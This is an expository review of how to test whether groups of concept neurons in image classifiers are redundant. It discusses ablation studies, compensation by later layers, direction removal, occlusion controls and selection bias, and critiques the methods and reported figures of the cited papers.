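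An experimenter could use PURE to remove only the dog part of a neuron, by replacing its activation on images in the dog cluster and leaving it unchanged on the others. If this harms recognition of dog breeds as much as removing the whole neuron does, but doesn't harm recognition of mazes, then removing the whole neuron harmed maze recognition because of the neuron's other concept. This would only partly solve the problem, because the clusters come from the strongest activations, and an image that activates the neuron moderately may fit neither cluster. The clustering algorithm also splits a neuron with a single concept into two if set to produce two clusters, so the experimenter has to check that the clusters really differ. PURE's evaluation also relied on CLIP to measure similarity, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest checking those measurements with people or in controlled settings.

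### How common are polysemantic neurons?

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for finding them. They take the 50 patches that activate a neuron most strongly, convert them into CLIP embeddings, split them into two to five clusters and compute

PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

Ŝ measures how well separated the clusters are, and Q̂ measures how closely they follow the images' class labels. D̂ is high if each cluster fits one text description much better than any other. Gupta and Kumar scale each score against randomised data so that chance gives about 0.5, so the product of the three scores is about 0.125 by chance.

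They compared the last two stages of a ResNet-50, layer 3 and layer 4, using enlarged small ImageNet photographs. The index was higher in layer 4, where the median neuron scored above the 75th percentile of layer 3. It separated real neurons from randomised data with an area under the ROC curve of 0.940 in layer 3 and 0.987 in layer 4. (One sentence of the paper gives 0.599 for layer 4, which contradicts its table and introduction.) If the index is right, concept groups from late layers need more checking than those from earlier layers.

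The score may not measure polysemanticity alone. A neuron that responds only to dogs could score highly if its patches form one cluster of terriers and another of spaniels, since these clusters follow class labels and have clear names. Neurons in late layers tend to be more specific to classes, so this may account for part of the increase. The randomisation for Ŝ is also odd, because it rotates the embeddings, which preserves all distances between patches and so should preserve the separation of the clusters.

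The rankings are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the old one. When they changed the text model, the correlation between the old and new description scores was about 0.21. The index is probably good enough to flag neurons for inspection. An experimenter could then repeat the removal with the flagged neurons left out of the group, though the group would be smaller.

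### When later layers make up for the loss

Compensation makes a group look more redundant than its members are. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other sentences, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the most likely next word. In their examples, an attention layer two layers later contributed more. Late fully connected layers, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

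If this happens in a vision network, the group is still functionally redundant to the extent that the network stays accurate without it. But later layers account for that redundancy, so the result isn't evidence that the group's neurons duplicate each other or that other neurons in their layer carry the same information.

Residual connections make this problem worse. A block with such a connection adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

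y = x + f(x)

In a network without residual connections or other bypasses, all the information that later layers receive about the image passes through the layer being tested. If accuracy doesn't drop after pruning, the remaining neurons must carry enough information to support it. With residual connections, the block's input x also travels around the block, and later blocks may be able to detect the dog's face from it again. In a ResNet or a vision transformer, a flat accuracy curve is therefore weaker evidence that the removed neurons duplicated others in their layer.

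The network may also have already been doing what looks like a response to the removal. Suppose a group adds 10 to the score for "Maltese dog", and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of the group's contribution. The net effect is 6, so removing the group lowers the score by 6. Someone who expected a drop of 10 might conclude that the network had repaired the other 4, although the later neuron works the same way as before. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair in language models generally works like this. It gradually varied the signal of a few important neurons in four models, and 68 of the 81 later units it tested responded roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 opposed the signal, as in the example. Gradual change is more informative than complete removal here because a backup that switches on only after a certain loss would make the response bend instead of following a straight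 line.

Such opposition may be less typical of vision networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven families of language models. They cite earlier work which found that the contributions of different layers in vision transformers are positively similar. But individual neurons could still oppose each other, because these results are averages over whole layers.

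### Is there compensation in vision networks?

There is little direct evidence, and most of it concerns whole layers or blocks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted parts of trained classifiers without retraining them. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, most single deletions had no noticeable effect, and the error was still only around 20% after ten deletions.

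Veit and colleagues point out that the signal in a residual network can go through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block closes half of these paths, whereas VGG has only one path to begin with. They conclude that the paths don't depend strongly on each other. The network may therefore be robust without any compensation, because the remaining paths go on contributing roughly what they did before.

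Gandelsman and colleagues come closer to showing compensation. In one version of CLIP, they replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 with their means and let the later layers recompute their outputs. Accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. In a second experiment, they removed only the part of these neurons' influence that passes through later attention layers straight to the output, and kept everything else as it was in the intact network. Accuracy was 29.6%, even though this removed less. They attribute the difference to self-repair, but it could also arise because the second experiment makes the output inconsistent by removing some of the neurons' influence and keeping the rest.

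*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) has the most careful controls. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the image patches as a sequence. Replacing one block's output with its mean lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on the size of the model. Replacing all blocks of one type at once lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from replacing each of them alone.

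Kousar and Zia also added disturbances of exactly the same size with their channels shuffled, to test whether size was responsible for the damage. These did about as much damage as the real removals when applied to one block, but their combined damage grew much less than that of the real removals when applied to all blocks of a type. So the blocks seem to make up for the loss of each other's content, which can't be seen by removing one block at a time. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining blocks change what they do or already carried the same information.

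A similar shuffle could serve as a control for a concept group. The experimenter would record how removing the group changes the next layer's input, shuffle that change across that layer's channels, and add it to the intact network. If the shuffled change harms the classification of dog breeds as much as the real one does, the damage is only weak evidence about dog faces.

### Finding the neurons that compensate

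Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for backups by removing each candidate twice, once from the intact network and once after removing the group S. The score for candidate u is

growth(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

where the effect is the size of the change in the network's output. A neuron that matters equally in both situations scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores highly because it begins to matter only once S has gone.

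Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-small, in which earlier research had identified three attention heads that supply a missing name and eight that act as backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin between the correct name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. The growth score separated the backups from the other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the growth score no longer identified the backups, so damage in general does not explain the result.

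They also removed the main heads while holding the recovered backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell sharply. The same check would be useful for a concept group. If accuracy on dog breeds survives the removal of the group but collapses when a few later neurons are also held at their original activations, those neurons were compensating. The method needs two runs for each candidate, which is practical for a few thousand neurons. However, they tested it only on attention heads in language models. If a vision network spreads its compensation over hundreds of neurons, the effect of each one may be too small to notice.

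### Concepts spread over a whole layer

If hundreds of neurons each carry a small part of a concept, removing one does almost nothing, and the concept can seem unimportant. Even a group of ten may hold too little of the signal for its removal to matter. In this case, it helps to remove a direction from the whole layer. Write the layer's activations as a list a, and let v be a list of weights, scaled to length 1, that represents the concept. One simple choice for v is the difference between the average activations on pictures with and without dog faces. The edited activations are

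a′ = a − (a · v) v

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, every entry of v is 0.1, and a dog face raises each neuron's activation by 0.1. The signal along v then rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Resetting one neuron to its usual value lowers the signal by 0.01, and resetting ten lowers it by 0.1, while removing the direction v eliminates the whole increase.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found an extreme case in a language model with 125 million parameters. Some of its units explicitly compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two inputs. One unit in the first layer distinguished function words and punctuation from content words, but disabling it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction, and 228 times as much for a unit that marked the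 ends of sentences. Oskin concludes that removing only single units from a redundant network systematically underestimates their importance.

Some of the 148-fold difference may arise simply because activations in a 768-dimensional space usually vary little along a random direction, so removing that direction changes little. A stricter control would remove a direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along v. The model's design is also unusual, and vision networks may distribute concepts differently.

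Direction removal can't determine which neurons are redundant. Suppose a later neuron detects dogs by adding the activations of two neurons, so that v points equally towards both. If the two are copies, a dog gives (1, 1), and removing v leaves (0, 0). If one detects terriers and the other spaniels, a terrier gives (1, 0), and removing v leaves (0.5, −0.5). The sum is zero in both cases, so the network fails to detect the dog whether or not the neurons are interchangeable. The second case also produces a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron never has and which may disturb later layers.

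Directions for different concepts can also overlap. If the directions for "dog face" and "fur" have a cosine of 0.5, removing "dog face" also removes 0.5² = 25% of the signal along "fur", so the damage overstates how much the network relies on faces. Comparing accuracy on furry animals without dog-like faces before and after the removal would reveal some of this overlap, but it may be impossible to separate the two concepts completely.

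### Can the network recognise the class without the concept?

Photographs of dogs usually show the body as well as the face, and often a lawn or a lead. A network may be able to recognise the breed in such pictures without any of its face neurons. Accuracy would then stay high even if the whole group were pruned, and the neurons would look redundant only because the test images made the concept unnecessary.

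To detect this, an experimenter can change the concept in the images and leave everything else as it is. The simplest version covers the dog's face and tests the network with and without the group. The accuracies below are invented:

| Intact network, face visible | Intact network, face covered | Group removed, face visible | Group removed, face covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
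| 80% | 78% | 79% | 77% | The network hardly needs the face in these images, so they can't show whether the group is redundant. |
| 80% | 50% | 78% | 49% | The network uses the face, but other neurons can supply the information. |
| 80% | 50% | 52% | 50% | Most of the information about the face comes from the group. |
| 80% | 50% | 52% | 25% | The group also contributes something besides the face. |

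Without the covered images, the first two cases would look almost identical, and so would the last two.

Covering the face with a grey rectangle also adds edges that don't occur in ordinary photographs. Kousar and Zia note that, in general, removing part of an image makes it less like the network's training images. Covering an equally large part of the dog's body or the background shows how much damage the rectangle does by itself. The experimenter can also leave the face visible and paste the dog onto an unrelated background. If the network without the group does well on the original photographs but much worse than the intact network on the new backgrounds, the surroundings had been making up for the loss of the group.

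In the skin-lesion experiment with SemanticLens, for example, only the images tinted red revealed that the pruned network still relied on redness.

Gupta and Kumar tested ten neurons in layer 4 of the ResNet-50 by replacing single patches. When they replaced the patch that activated a neuron most strongly with another from the same cluster, the activation rose by 0.15 relative to the neuron's typical range. It fell when the new patch came from an unrelated neuron or from the neuron's other cluster, although the patch from the other cluster was also among the 50 that activated the neuron most strongly in their own photographs. This is possibly because the neuron also responds to what surrounds the patch, in which case a pasted dog face may not have the same effect as a face in its normal place. The experiment measured activations and not accuracy, so it shows what drives a neuron but not whether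 the network needs that neuron.

### How the choice of neurons affects the result

Choosing and testing a group of neurons on the same images can make the group look more important than it is, sometimes considerably. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons and removing any one of them has no real effect on dog accuracy. If chance alone makes the measured drops in accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the ten largest drops will average about 1.2 points. On new images, the average drop for those same ten neurons will be close to zero.

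Overlap with the test set does less harm if the shared images only supply replacement values. Kousar and Zia computed their means from images that were also in the test set. When they repeated the evaluation on 48,000 images they had not used to compute the means, no effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points.

Testing on new images doesn't correct a bias in which neurons the experimenter selects. Ranking neurons by the damage from removing each one alone can put exact copies at the bottom, so a group of "important dog neurons" chosen this way will tend to look indispensable. Other measures on the intact network don't necessarily help. Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a component that does nothing. Selecting neurons for similarity creates the opposite bias, towards copies.

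It is safest to group neurons by a rule that doesn't depend on the results of removing them, such as a shared label, and to fix the list before the first test. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* chose its units from the model's weights alone and didn't revise the list. Even with these precautions, the result applies only to groups formed by the rule used.

### Width, training time and dropout

If all dog neurons contribute equally to recognising dogs, removing ten takes away 20% of the signal in a layer with 50 of them, but only 5% in a layer with 200. The group in the wider layer will look more redundant, even if its neurons are no more alike. Reporting the share of dog neurons removed as well as their number makes the comparison fairer, but wide layers may also contain more near-copies, and adjusting for group size doesn't separate these two effects.

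Position in the network also matters. In MambaVision, disturbances of the same relative size did several times more damage at the attention blocks than at the Mamba blocks, and the attention blocks always come last within a stage. This affects comparisons of raw accuracy losses between layers, but random groups from the same layer control for it.

Networks can also become more fragile as they train. Oskin removed the same number of random ordinary units from each layer of his language model at different points in training. Removing them raised the loss by 1.11 after 50,000 steps, 1.62 after 100,000, and 4.63 at the end. An experimenter who tested only a concept group might have concluded that its neurons had become more specialised, when the network had become more sensitive to the removal of any units.

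Dropout affects the number of stand-ins more directly. If each neuron is switched off 40% of the time during training, a feature that depends on one neuron is available only 60% of the time. With two copies that switch off independently, at least one is available 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time, and with three it is about 94%. A group from a network trained with dropout may therefore be redundant for a reason that doesn't apply to other networks. But networks trained without dropout can also have stand-ins, as the model that McGrath and colleagues studied did.

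These alternatives matter when the experimenter wants to explain the redundancy by the shared concept, though the redundancy in the tested network is real either way. If removing matched random groups from the same layer does as little damage to the classes that depend on them as removing concept groups does, the layer's width or the use of dropout is a more likely explanation than the shared concept.

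## What happens when concept groups are removed from vision networks?

The most direct test of redundancy within a concept group would remove its members one at a time, with all weights fixed, and compare the damage with that from removing neurons in matched random groups. Several similar experiments on image classifiers provide only indirect evidence about concept groups, because they remove single neurons, the neurons with the most influence on a class, clusters of neurons that are active together, or connections between neurons that share a concept.

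### Do neurons with a clear preference matter more?

Morcos and colleagues asked whether neurons that prefer one class are more important to a network than neurons that respond to many. They defined class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The value is 0 if the neuron is equally active on all classes and 1 if it is active on only one. A neuron that is equally active on cats and dogs, and silent on the other eight classes of CIFAR-10, has a selectivity of 0.8.

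Researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small digit classifier, a neuron's selectivity hardly predicted the damage (the rank correlation was 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

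Removing a selective neuron can have little effect on overall accuracy because that measure averages over all classes. This is a simpler explanation than other neurons standing in for the one removed. If removing a selective neuron lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on only one of ten classes, overall accuracy falls by 3 points. If removing an unselective neuron lowers accuracy by 5 points on every class, overall accuracy falls by 5 points. The selective neuron seems less important by overall accuracy, even though one class depends heavily on it.

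Zhou and colleagues therefore measured each class separately. Besides the bed neuron, whose removal mainly affected youth hostels and bedrooms, they found a neuron for waterfalls in the same kind of network. Removing it lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also affected fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although overall accuracy never fell by as much as one point. The largest drop among 365 classes is always partly due to chance, but chance would not explain why the affected classes in their examples matched what the neuron detected. A few classes improved slightly after a removal, but they had no recognisable connection to the neuron's concept.

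With the weights fixed, nothing else in the network fully made up for the loss of the waterfall neuron. This is good evidence that the neuron is not functionally redundant for that class. However, the layer may contain other waterfall neurons that could replace each other.

Researchers disagree about how far these results show that selective neurons matter. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of only about −0.22 between a neuron's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy on any class when it is removed. The correlation is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Barrett and Morcos had both worked on the original study. The selective but unimportant neurons may be duplicates, or the network may make little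 use of them.

Zhou and colleagues measured how well each neuron's activation map matched a concept that people had outlined in images. This match predicted the neuron's largest effect on any one class's accuracy, when removed, even less well than class selectivity did. They suggest that a concept neuron spreads its contribution over many classes, as a wheel neuron might for cars, buses and bicycles. If so, a test of a concept group needs to cover every class that involves the concept.

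### Removing several neurons in sequence

Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed that a neuron's selectivity doesn't predict the damage from removing it alone, but when they removed several neurons cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) attribute the difference to redundancy across neurons, which single removals can miss.

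They mention this explanation in passing but don't test it. Small reductions in the network's margins could have the same effect, since several reductions may have to add up before a prediction changes. The neurons removed in such a sequence may also prefer different classes, in which case they don't form a concept group.

The paper proposes a stricter test. If a network depends on neurons that are selective for a feature such as curves, removing one should lower accuracy on images with curves in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network depends more on patterns spread over many neurons, removing the corresponding direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons. A redundant group would violate the first prediction, because its neurons would be highly selective but removing any one of them would lower accuracy only slightly.

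Zhou and colleagues targeted one class at a time, removing at each step the neuron whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

This procedure can detect some backup neurons. If a weaker bed-detecting neuron takes over after the search removes the main one, removing it does more damage than before, so the search is likely to find it at a later step. But the search can miss exact copies, because removing only the first has no effect.

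The figures of 28 and 40 points are probably too high. The search seems to have used the same validation images as the final measurement, so some of the chosen neurons may have looked important only by chance. The results for random neurons don't have this bias.

### What makes networks resistant to random removal?

If many neurons have stand-ins, a network should tolerate the loss of random neurons. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with partly or completely shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks were more sensitive to the removal of random neurons than networks trained on the correct labels. They propose that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to affect something the network uses. On this account, networks trained on correct labels are robust because they have spare neurons, which are functionally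 redundant but need not duplicate other neurons.

Networks trained with dropout are a better place to look for copies. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that such a network could copy information into just enough neurons to withstand the dropout rate. Its accuracy would then hold steady until the share of removed neurons reached that rate, and fall afterward. They trained small digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on shuffled labels behaved roughly as predicted, since their accuracy on the training images changed little up to the dropout rate and fell soon after it.

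Networks trained on the correct labels continued to do well even when the fraction of neurons removed exceeded the dropout rate, and all three rates made them about equally robust. Having only the minimum number of copies needed to survive dropout can't explain this. The experiment didn't identify which neurons were copies, so the shape of the performance curve is the only evidence for copying, even in networks trained on shuffled labels.

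Batch normalisation also made networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the class selectivity of individual neurons while increasing the information each carried about the class. A neuron can be informative without being selective if it carries a little information about each of several classes. If a dog group is removed from such a network, the neurons that compensate may be ones that no labelling method would associate with dogs.

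### Removing the neurons that influence a class most

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, combine removing neurons with a method for grouping them by concept. They start from the output for one class, such as "bee", and work backwards through the network. At each step, they look for the neurons in the previous layer that most affect what a given neuron responds to.

They characterise a neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most, taken from pictures that the network assigns to the class. The "core" neurons for it are the ones in the previous layer whose removal changes this set of patches most. If only 10 of the original 50 are still among the top 50 after a removal, the overlap is 0.2, and a smaller overlap means a larger effect. Testing every combination would take too long, so Cao and colleagues estimate each earlier neuron's influence with integrated gradients:

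T = Σ x · (1/N) Σₙ y′(n·x/N)

Here x is the earlier neuron's activation, and y′ is the rate at which the later neuron's response changes with x. The inner sum runs over N = 50 steps from near zero to the actual activation, and the outer sum runs over the patches and the positions within them. The earlier neurons with the largest absolute scores, usually 16 for each later neuron, become the core neurons.

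As a check, each core set for 50 later neurons was compared with 100 random sets of the same size, and the core sets almost always changed the top patches more. For single neurons, the scores also correlated with the measured overlap at over 0.6 in every layer. For larger sets, the sum of the scores predicted the effect less well, and redundancy among the neurons could be one reason.

To group the core neurons, Cao and colleagues first divide each neuron's top patches into clusters, using the average activations that the patches produce across the layer. A polysemantic neuron can therefore have one cluster of petals and another of leaves. They then cluster these patch clusters across neurons. Two neurons belong to the same group if any of their patch clusters end up together, and one neuron can be in several groups.

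The tests of the core neurons used ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and 50 random ImageNet classes. One version masked only the core neurons, and the other masked everything except them. Both versions used 4, 8 or 16 core neurons per later neuron, in single layers and in several layers at once, and compared the results with those for equal numbers of random neurons.

Masking the core neurons always did more damage than masking random ones. The difference was largest in layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where masking the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking random neurons had a minimal effect. Networks that kept only the core neurons also did much better than those that kept only random ones.

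This can involve many more than 16 neurons. The output for the class has 16 core neurons, and each of these has up to 16 of its own in the layer before, so there may be as many as 256 two layers before the output. The random sets were equally large, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But Cao and colleagues didn't match them for activation size, and the score T tends to be higher for neurons with large activations. Part of the difference may therefore come from removing a larger share of the layer's total signal.

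Since the method selects neurons for their influence, removing them all should cause a drop, and the result confirms that the selection works. The drop doesn't measure redundancy within the groups, because a set of influential neurons can contain copies. For example, two copies might each have an activation of 1 and feed a stage that adds them but can't output more than 1. Removing either copy leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients usually raises both activations together from zero, so the output rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays level. The gradient for each copy is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which gives each a score of 0.5. Both can therefore be core neurons, and masking both destroys the output, although the network needs only one.

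The results for retained neurons tell us more about the rest of the layer. In ResNet-50, enlarging the core set by half barely improved accuracy, even though Cao and colleagues chose the added neurons for their importance according to another method. The added neurons seem to be functionally redundant as long as the core neurons are present. But if accuracy counts only pictures of the class the neurons were chosen for, such as bees, the network could score well by labelling too many pictures "bee".

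### Removing the "petal" neurons from the class "bee"

Cao and colleagues come closest to pruning a concept group in an example about mistaken predictions. Earlier research had compared captions of images and concluded that ResNet-50 associates flower petals with bees. Captions can show that petals are common in the pictures that the network labels "bee", but not that petals cause the label. Cao and colleagues found three groups of core neurons for the "bee" class in the network's last block, which responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees.

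The score for how strongly an image activates a group is the geometric mean of its neurons' activations, each divided by that neuron's maximum. If four neurons are all at 0.8 of their maximums, the score is 0.8, but if any one of them is inactive, the score is zero. Most of the images that the network wrongly labelled "bee" had high scores for petals and green backgrounds.

Masking every neuron in one of these groups drastically changed the predicted probabilities, and the network no longer predicted "bee". Masking random neurons had a negligible effect. Cao and colleagues also found that the pictures whose "bee" score fell most when a group was masked contained that group's feature. Some of these pictures were patches from the collection used to define the groups, so this check is not fully independent.

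In the pictures the network misclassified, neurons outside the "petal" group evidently didn't provide enough evidence to maintain the prediction. This suggests limited backup outside the group, but only for a few pictures and one wrong label. The group contains only petal neurons that strongly influence "bee". Other petal neurons may carry the same information but have small weights towards this class. Because a neuron can belong to several groups, removing the petal group may also remove some of the evidence from green backgrounds.

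The example does not show whether the petal neurons can replace each other, because Cao and colleagues masked the whole group together. A high score for petals means that all the neurons in the group are active at once. This would happen if they were copies of each other, but also if they separately detected the colour, edge and texture of a petal. Restoring one neuron at a time and checking whether the network predicts "bee" again would help distinguish these cases.

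### Clusters that do less damage than random neurons

Hod and colleagues' clusters are a more neutral test because they didn't select neurons for their influence. They represented each network as a graph of linked neurons, where the strength of a link was either the size of the weight between two neurons or the squared rank correlation of their activations. They then used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to divide the graph into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The correlation-based clusters are closer to concept groups, although squaring the correlation means that a neuron activated by dogs and one suppressed by dogs can end up in the same cluster.

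They removed each cluster's neurons within one layer by setting their weights to zero, and compared the damage x with the average damage μ from random groups of the same size. Their effect measure is the average of

2x / (x + μ)

over all clusters. It is 1 if the cluster and the random groups do equal damage, 1.33 if the cluster does twice as much, and 0.67 if it does half as much. They applied the same formula to the difference between the most and the least affected class, which should be large if a cluster serves particular classes. To see whether the neurons of a cluster respond to similar things, they also generated an image that activates the entire cluster as strongly as possible. The table gives the results for clusters based on correlations, formed separately for each layer:

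| Network and images | Loss of overall accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to one generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.97 | – |

In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the clusters were by far the most coherent, since a single image could excite a whole cluster much more than a random group. But removing them did slightly less damage than removing random neurons, and the damage was spread more evenly across the classes.

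Redundancy within the clusters can't explain this, because it would have the opposite effect. If copies were common and had no backup elsewhere, removing a cluster of similar neurons should do more damage than removing a random group. For example, suppose a layer of 40 neurons consists of ten sets of four copies, where one copy from each set is enough. A concept is lost only when its complete set is removed, and removing four random neurons almost never does this, because only 10 of the 91,390 possible groups of four are complete sets.

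The pattern fits better with neurons outside the cluster serving as backup, or with the network hardly using the cluster. Rarely active neurons may also be correlated and so be clustered together. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters perform coherent tasks that are not specific to a class. Removing a cluster that detects a common texture, for instance, would affect all classes about equally.

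Clusters also varied widely around these averages. Even in networks where the average was below 1, more clusters than chance would predict did more damage when removed than nearly all of their random groups. So some clusters were very important, while many others mattered less than random neurons. In VGG-16, the average was above 1 for all four ways of forming clusters, ranging from 1.08 to 1.25. This would happen if the neurons in a cluster were copies of one another with no backup outside the cluster. It would also happen if the clustered neurons had large weights, because Hod and colleagues matched the random groups only for size and layer.

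The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights, which could also have caused some of the redundancy. Hod and colleagues compared them with networks trained without either, partly to check whether redundancy was the only cause of their results. But the removal results reported for this second set of networks are identical to those for the generated images, so one set of numbers was probably copied by mistake. Readers can't rely on the comparison until it is corrected.

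### Cutting the connections between related concepts

Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptFlow*, attribute a flat accuracy curve to redundant backups. They trained a small convolutional network to decide whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and labelled the images with 21 concepts at three levels: strokes such as "vertical", shapes such as "cornered", and the digits themselves. The intact network was 99.6% accurate.

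To find out which concepts a neuron represents, Mu and colleagues generate an image of the pattern it has learned, overlay it on an ordinary input, and run the result through the network. An attention module then scores each concept. Repeating this for many inputs shows how a neuron's score for "cornered shape", for example, varies from digit to digit. If that score varies closely with a next-layer neuron's score for "digit 7", they say that a conceptual pathway connects the two neurons.

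The researchers pruned connections rather than neurons. They set the weight between two neurons to zero if a pathway linked them, starting with the most strongly correlated pathways. Accuracy hardly changed at first, but it fell sharply to around 50%, which is no better than guessing, when they had pruned close to 30% of the connections. Accuracy declined more gradually when they pruned by the size of the weights. Removing connections without a pathway did the least damage, although accuracy was down to about 60% after they had removed almost 95% of them.

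According to Mu and colleagues, the curve starts out flat because many pathways have backups that convey similar meanings. This is possible, but at least three other explanations fit:

- The first connections may have been weak. The definition of a pathway depends on correlations between concept scores and ignores the weight between the neurons. Two neurons can have closely related scores because both respond to the same input, even if the connection between them is almost zero.
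- The task may have been too easy. A network that is right 99.6% of the time on a choice between two answers probably has large margins, so it can lose a good deal of evidence before many predictions change.
- The later collapse may have come from cutting off a layer. The network has 64, 64 and 128 neurons in its three layers, so there are 4,096 connections between the first two layers and 8,192 between the last two. Thirty per cent of the total is 3,686. If most of the pruned connections were between the first two layers, pruning could have removed up to 90% of the links there, and little information would have reached the last layer.

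The first two possibilities would make the curve flat even if there were no backups, and the third would make it fall even if no particular concept were lost. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the network gave the same answer for every digit.

A second experiment supports this suspicion. Mu and colleagues trained a network to tell carnivores from herbivores in pictures of ten animals, with an accuracy of 83.9%. Pruning conceptual pathways lowered accuracy to as little as 40%, while the other two methods lowered it to about 60%. The two answers are split 60 to 40 in these images, so a network that had stopped responding to the image would score 60% if it always gave the more common answer and 40% if it always gave the other. Mu and colleagues take the result below chance as a sign that the pruning destroyed essential meaning, but which answer such a network gives may depend on little more than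 the constant terms that remain.

The method that Gong and colleagues used to find backup attention heads could also test for backup pathways. Controls with the same number of connections in each layer and similar weights would show whether any backup is related to the shared concept. Even then, finding redundant connections would not show that the neurons are redundant, because a neuron that loses one connection can still send the same information through others.

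### Which claim does each experiment address?

Each experiment tests a different claim, and none isolates redundancy within a concept group. All of them use the network's original readout, so the results concern functional redundancy and do not show whether a newly fitted classifier could still recover the information.

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Control | Result | Redundancy claim |
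|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Single neurons | Neurons with lower class selectivity | Selective neurons were no more important overall | Single selective neurons are redundant for the whole task; a small share of affected classes could also explain the result |
| Zhou and colleagues | Single neurons | Overall accuracy compared with accuracy by class | Drops of up to 50 points on one class | Evidence against the redundancy of particular neurons for particular classes |
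| Zhou and colleagues | The 5 or 10 neurons most damaging to a class | Random neurons | Drops of about 28 and over 40 points; negligible for random neurons | Evidence against complete backup by the rest of the network, though selection inflates the drops |
| Cao and colleagues | All core neurons for a class | Equal numbers of random neurons | Much larger drops than for random neurons | Shows importance; doesn't test redundancy within groups |
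| Cao and colleagues | A whole "petal" or "green background" group | Random neurons | Mistaken "bee" predictions changed | Evidence against sufficient backup outside the group, for these pictures |
| Hod and colleagues | Clusters of connected or correlated neurons | 19 random groups of the same size and layer | More damage than random groups in VGG-16, about the same or less in ResNet-18 | Backup outside the cluster is possible where damage is low, but so are unused clusters |
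| Mu and colleagues | Connections between neurons with related concepts | Other connections; pruning by weight size | Little change at first, then about 50% accuracy near 30% pruned | Some connections are redundant; backups are one of several explanations |

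## Can a new classifier still read the information after neurons are removed?

If accuracy drops when neurons are removed and the network keeps its own readout, the removed neurons may have carried information that no other neuron did, or the surviving neurons may still carry it in a form that the old weights can't use. Fitting a new classifier to the surviving activations helps distinguish these cases. In the invented group of four exact copies with a threshold of 3.2, removing one copy lowered accuracy to 50%, but a new classifier can set its own threshold and score 100% even if only one copy remains. If the four neurons detect different quarters of the dogs, even a new classifier can reach at most 87.5% after one neuron is removed.

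*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small example. A model stores the same yes-or-no answer y in two activations, (y, y), and an experimenter removes the first, leaving (0, y). A classifier that relied on the first activation now fails, but a refitted one recovers y from the second. The model fails only if its later layers use the first activation.

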